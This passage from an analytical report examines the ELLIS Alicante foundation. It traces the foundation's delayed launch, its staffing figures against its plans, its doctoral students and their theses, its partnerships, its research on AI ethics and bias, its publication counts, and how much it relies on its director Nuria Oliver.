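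The accounts support this date. ELLIS Alicante had no staff in 2020 and owned no equipment at the end of that year. The oldest items in its later inventory are a monitor and a printer from 28 October 2021. It bought some furniture in November and four laptops on 21 December.

The pandemic plausibly explains the delay, but money probably mattered too. The foundation signed the agreement for its first large regional grant only about a month before the launch. Until then it had only smaller COVID-19 research grants, which could hardly have paid for a permanent team.

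### Research on COVID-19 without employees

The foundation used those smaller grants for what it called data science against COVID-19. It names two projects: AI4COVID19, with money from the BBVA Foundation, and CD4COVID, with money from Banco Santander and CRUE, the association of Spanish universities. The regional government also contributed.

In 2020, when it started, the foundation had project agreements with three universities in the region: Alicante, Miguel Hernández and Jaume I. Its 2022 accounts list two more universities and FISABIO, a regional foundation for health research.

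The foundation planned to use two contractors for its own research in 2020. One would work on models that predict how individuals and populations behave, and the other on the risks of using machine learning for important decisions, including in public health. Both subjects were relevant to a pandemic and became permanent research areas.

In 2021 ELLIS Alicante spent €187,186 on contractors and joint projects, almost three times what it spent on its own staff. In 2022 that spending fell to €18,524 and staff costs grew almost sixfold, as the foundation shifted from paying outsiders for research to employing its own researchers.

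The foundation's early achievements are hard to attribute. De Miguel mentions publications in the top 5% worldwide, several international awards and more than a hundred media appearances for 2021. The team had existed for only about three months by the end of that year, so Oliver and the outside researchers probably deserve most of the credit. Some of the attention was presumably for Oliver's work as the regional government's COVID-19 commissioner.

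### The first employees

At the end of 2021 the foundation had seven employees: Oliver as director, a head of operations, two office managers and three doctoral students. The head of operations was almost certainly de Miguel, who signed an article using that job title in June 2022.

The accounts list the students by sex but not by name. There were two men and one woman at the end of 2021, and four men and one woman a year later. The five students of that period who appear in later annual reports are Adrián Arnaiz-Rodríguez, Julien Colin, Aditya Gulati, Gergely Németh and Piera Riccio. Riccio is the only woman, so she was probably one of the first three. Colin probably joined later, because he spent five months of 2022 as a research assistant at Brown University.

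More than half of the first employees worked in management or administration. That is a lot for a research centre, but a new foundation has to do its own hiring, accounting and grant paperwork, which a university would do for its departments.

### Training doctoral students without awarding degrees

The foundation recruits its doctoral students through the ELLIS programme, and they enrol at the University of Alicante. ELLIS Alicante's *Annual Report 2025* describes the arrangement for eight students, all of whom have or had Oliver as their main supervisor. Besides the second supervisor that the programme requires, each has a professor at the University of Alicante as academic tutor. Miguel Ángel Lozano tutored five of them.

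The Valencian government and the Banco Sabadell Foundation jointly funded the first five students, according to ELLIS Alicante (2022). For their time abroad, Gulati went twice to the Bruno Kessler Foundation in Trento, Italy, and Colin returned to Brown for six months in 2025. Each went to work with their second supervisor.

Students from other universities come to Alicante under the same programme. Benedikt Höltgen came from Tübingen for six months in 2024 and 2025. Mengting Wei came from Oulu in Finland for three months in late 2025 to study bias in the faces produced by four American and four Chinese AI models.

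Riccio, for example, studied cinema and media engineering and then data science, and worked as a research assistant in Oslo before starting her doctorate in Alicante. There she studied the social effects of the algorithms on social media platforms. Her second supervisor was Thomas Hofmann at ETH Zurich, and she spent four months at Osaka University with Noa García, a co-author.

One of her studies, *ImageSet2Text*, introduced a method for making a computer describe what a collection of images has in common, a problem nobody had solved well. The method combined language models, models that can also analyse images, and a structured representation of knowledge. She and her colleagues tested it on several kinds of collections and used it to describe how art made by people differed from images made by AI. Such descriptions could help researchers find biases in AI-generated images that are hard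 to see one picture at a time.

Riccio, Arnaiz and Németh defended their theses in September 2025, about four years after the launch, and Gulati followed in December. These were the foundation's first four doctorates. Arnaiz and Gulati stayed as postdoctoral researchers, while Riccio and Németh left. Keeping two of the four is a reasonable result for a foundation that wants to attract talent to the region, although postdoctoral jobs are usually temporary.

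### Staff numbers

| Year | Average staff | Staff at year end | Doctoral students | Postdocs | Management and administration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 4.78 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 7.10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 | 7.63 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 10.22 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 8.85 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The average for 2021 can't cover the whole year if hiring began in October, because seven people employed for three months would average only 1.75 over twelve months. The foundation presumably counted only the months in which it had staff.

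The postdoc in 2023 is also inferred. ELLIS Alicante's *Cuentas anuales 2023* has no category for postdocs but lists a man in senior management alongside Oliver. He was probably Erik Derner, a robotics and AI researcher from Prague who was a postdoc at the foundation by then.

The team was largest at the end of 2023 and shrank in 2025, mainly because students finished. Riccio, Németh and Derner left in the summer and autumn, and two new doctoral students, Diego Miguel Lozano and Kim Zierahn, arrived in November.

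The foundation has never employed as many people as it planned. It planned for 21 employees in 2022 and had 8 at the end of the year. It planned for 14 in 2023 and had 11, and for 11 in 2025 and had 9. The gap narrowed mostly because the foundation planned for fewer employees.

ELLIS's website lists ten researchers in the Alicante unit, more than the foundation's entire staff at the end of 2025, including administrators. The number probably includes people the foundation doesn't employ. For instance, ELLIS Alicante's *Annual Report 2024* names Oliver, Derner and eight doctoral students, ten people in all, but two of the students, Höltgen and Kajetan Schweighofer from Linz, belonged to other universities and used Alicante as their second institution.

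The foundation's own figures can make it look larger than it is. For 2025 it counts 11 doctoral students, four postdocs, seven visiting researchers and 21 associated researchers. The student and postdoc counts include people who left during the year, and the associated researchers are collaborators who work elsewhere. Eleven of the 21 supervise or tutor the foundation's students, or did so until those students graduated.

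### Growth through partnerships

Since the staff stayed small, the foundation grew mostly by working with others. Its closest partner is the University of Alicante. The two reached a general agreement in July 2022 and set up a joint AI research unit in 2023, under an agreement that runs until 2027. The unit brings the foundation no money, but the university provides tutors, degrees and interns. They also work together on a university chair in ethical and responsible AI.

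Sara Sansalvador de la Fuente, one of those interns, came from the university in 2023. She later wrote a paper with Derner, Oliver and two others on measuring how unequally men and women appear in the texts used to train language models. Derner applied the method to both English and Valencian. The Valencian work is useful locally because large AI companies have little reason to check a language with relatively few speakers.

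The foundation's biggest early event was the ELLIS doctoral symposium on AI for social good, held from 19 to 23 September 2022. ELLIS Alicante (2022) announced it as the network's first major conference in Spain and expected 200 students and experts on the university's campus. The foundation later reported 150 doctoral students from 18 countries in *Simposio Doctoral ELLIS 2021* (2022), whose title gives the wrong year. The event was ambitious for an organisation with about eight employees, even with help from the university and the ELLIS doctoral programme.

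The foundation is one of 28 partners in ELIAS, an EU project that began in 2023 and studies AI for a sustainable planet. It is also one of 27 partners in ELLIOT, an EU project that began in 2025 and aims to develop advanced European models that can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

Intel also chose the foundation to take part in the research centre RESUMAIS. The foundation's involvement seems to consist mainly of receiving Intel's gift for Oliver's research on responsible systems. The latest accounts date the agreement to 2024, but the 2023 accounts already list it, along with almost €27,000 of income from Intel that year.

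In May 2026 ELLIS Alicante organised a two-day workshop in the city for the network's programme on human-centric machine learning, which Oliver had helped to direct.

The foundation counted 16 new collaboration agreements in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Its partnerships grew more slowly than its count of agreements, which includes internships for individual students and visits by individual researchers.

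### Research areas and publications

Most of the foundation's research is on the ethics and social impact of AI. Of the ten projects in its 2025 report, seven are in that area, two are on models of human behaviour and one is on interactive systems.

Gulati's thesis, one of the projects on human behaviour, examined the "attractiveness halo effect", people's tendency to assume that attractive people have other good qualities. He first ran a study with more than 2,700 participants on faces with and without beauty filters. In experiments with 12,000 artificial faces, he then found that image generators also associate attractiveness with intelligence and trustworthiness. Programs that guess a person's gender made more mistakes with less attractive faces, particularly those of non-white women.

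The only project on interactive systems is Lucile Favero's educational chatbot, Maike, meant to teach by asking questions instead of giving answers. In their work on ethics, Höltgen and Oliver examined whether an algorithm discriminates less if it isn't given data on which group a person belongs to. Some researchers consider withholding this information naive, because other data can reveal the group indirectly. Höltgen and Oliver found that it can reduce discrimination without necessarily making predictions less accurate.

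The foundation had produced about 90 publications by the end of 2025, according to its own figures. Its brochure gives a total of 41 papers and probably dates from late 2023 or 2024, since it mentions six doctoral students and Favero, the sixth, joined in November 2023. The annual reports list 19 publications for 2024 and 29 for 2025. The total is lower if the brochure already includes some papers from 2024. By this count, the foundation had fewer than 100 publications at the end of 2025, but it has probably passed 100 by now if it kept up its pace in 2026.

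The count is also generous, because the 2025 list includes doctoral theses, preprints and the same workshop paper about beauty filters twice. About half of the entries are from workshops and similar events, where papers are usually shorter and easier to get accepted than at the main conferences. But the list also includes papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, which is a good result for so few researchers.

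### Reliance on Nuria Oliver

Oliver is the only senior scientist on the foundation's staff. She is the main supervisor of its doctoral students and the principal investigator for both of Intel's gifts. If she left, the foundation would need someone else to supervise its students, and it might have to renegotiate with Intel.

Much of the foundation's reputation also depends on her. She has been vice president of ELLIS and won the 2025 Julio Rey Pastor award, Spain's national research prize for mathematics and information technology. Both make it easier for the foundation to recruit students and find partners, but it would lose that advantage if she left.

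Few of the eight awards that the foundation lists for 2024 were for its team's work. Five went to Oliver personally, two went to Derner for his doctoral thesis in Prague, and one was for an article from 2014, six years before the foundation existed.

In 2025 the younger researchers began to win awards themselves. A team led by Favero won an international competition for programs that generate critical questions about an argument, and Arnaiz won prizes for the best paper and best poster at a workshop on machine learning with graphs. The foundation has also begun to share some supervision. Derner, now back in Prague, is the second supervisor of Diego Miguel Lozano, one of the students who arrived in November 2025.
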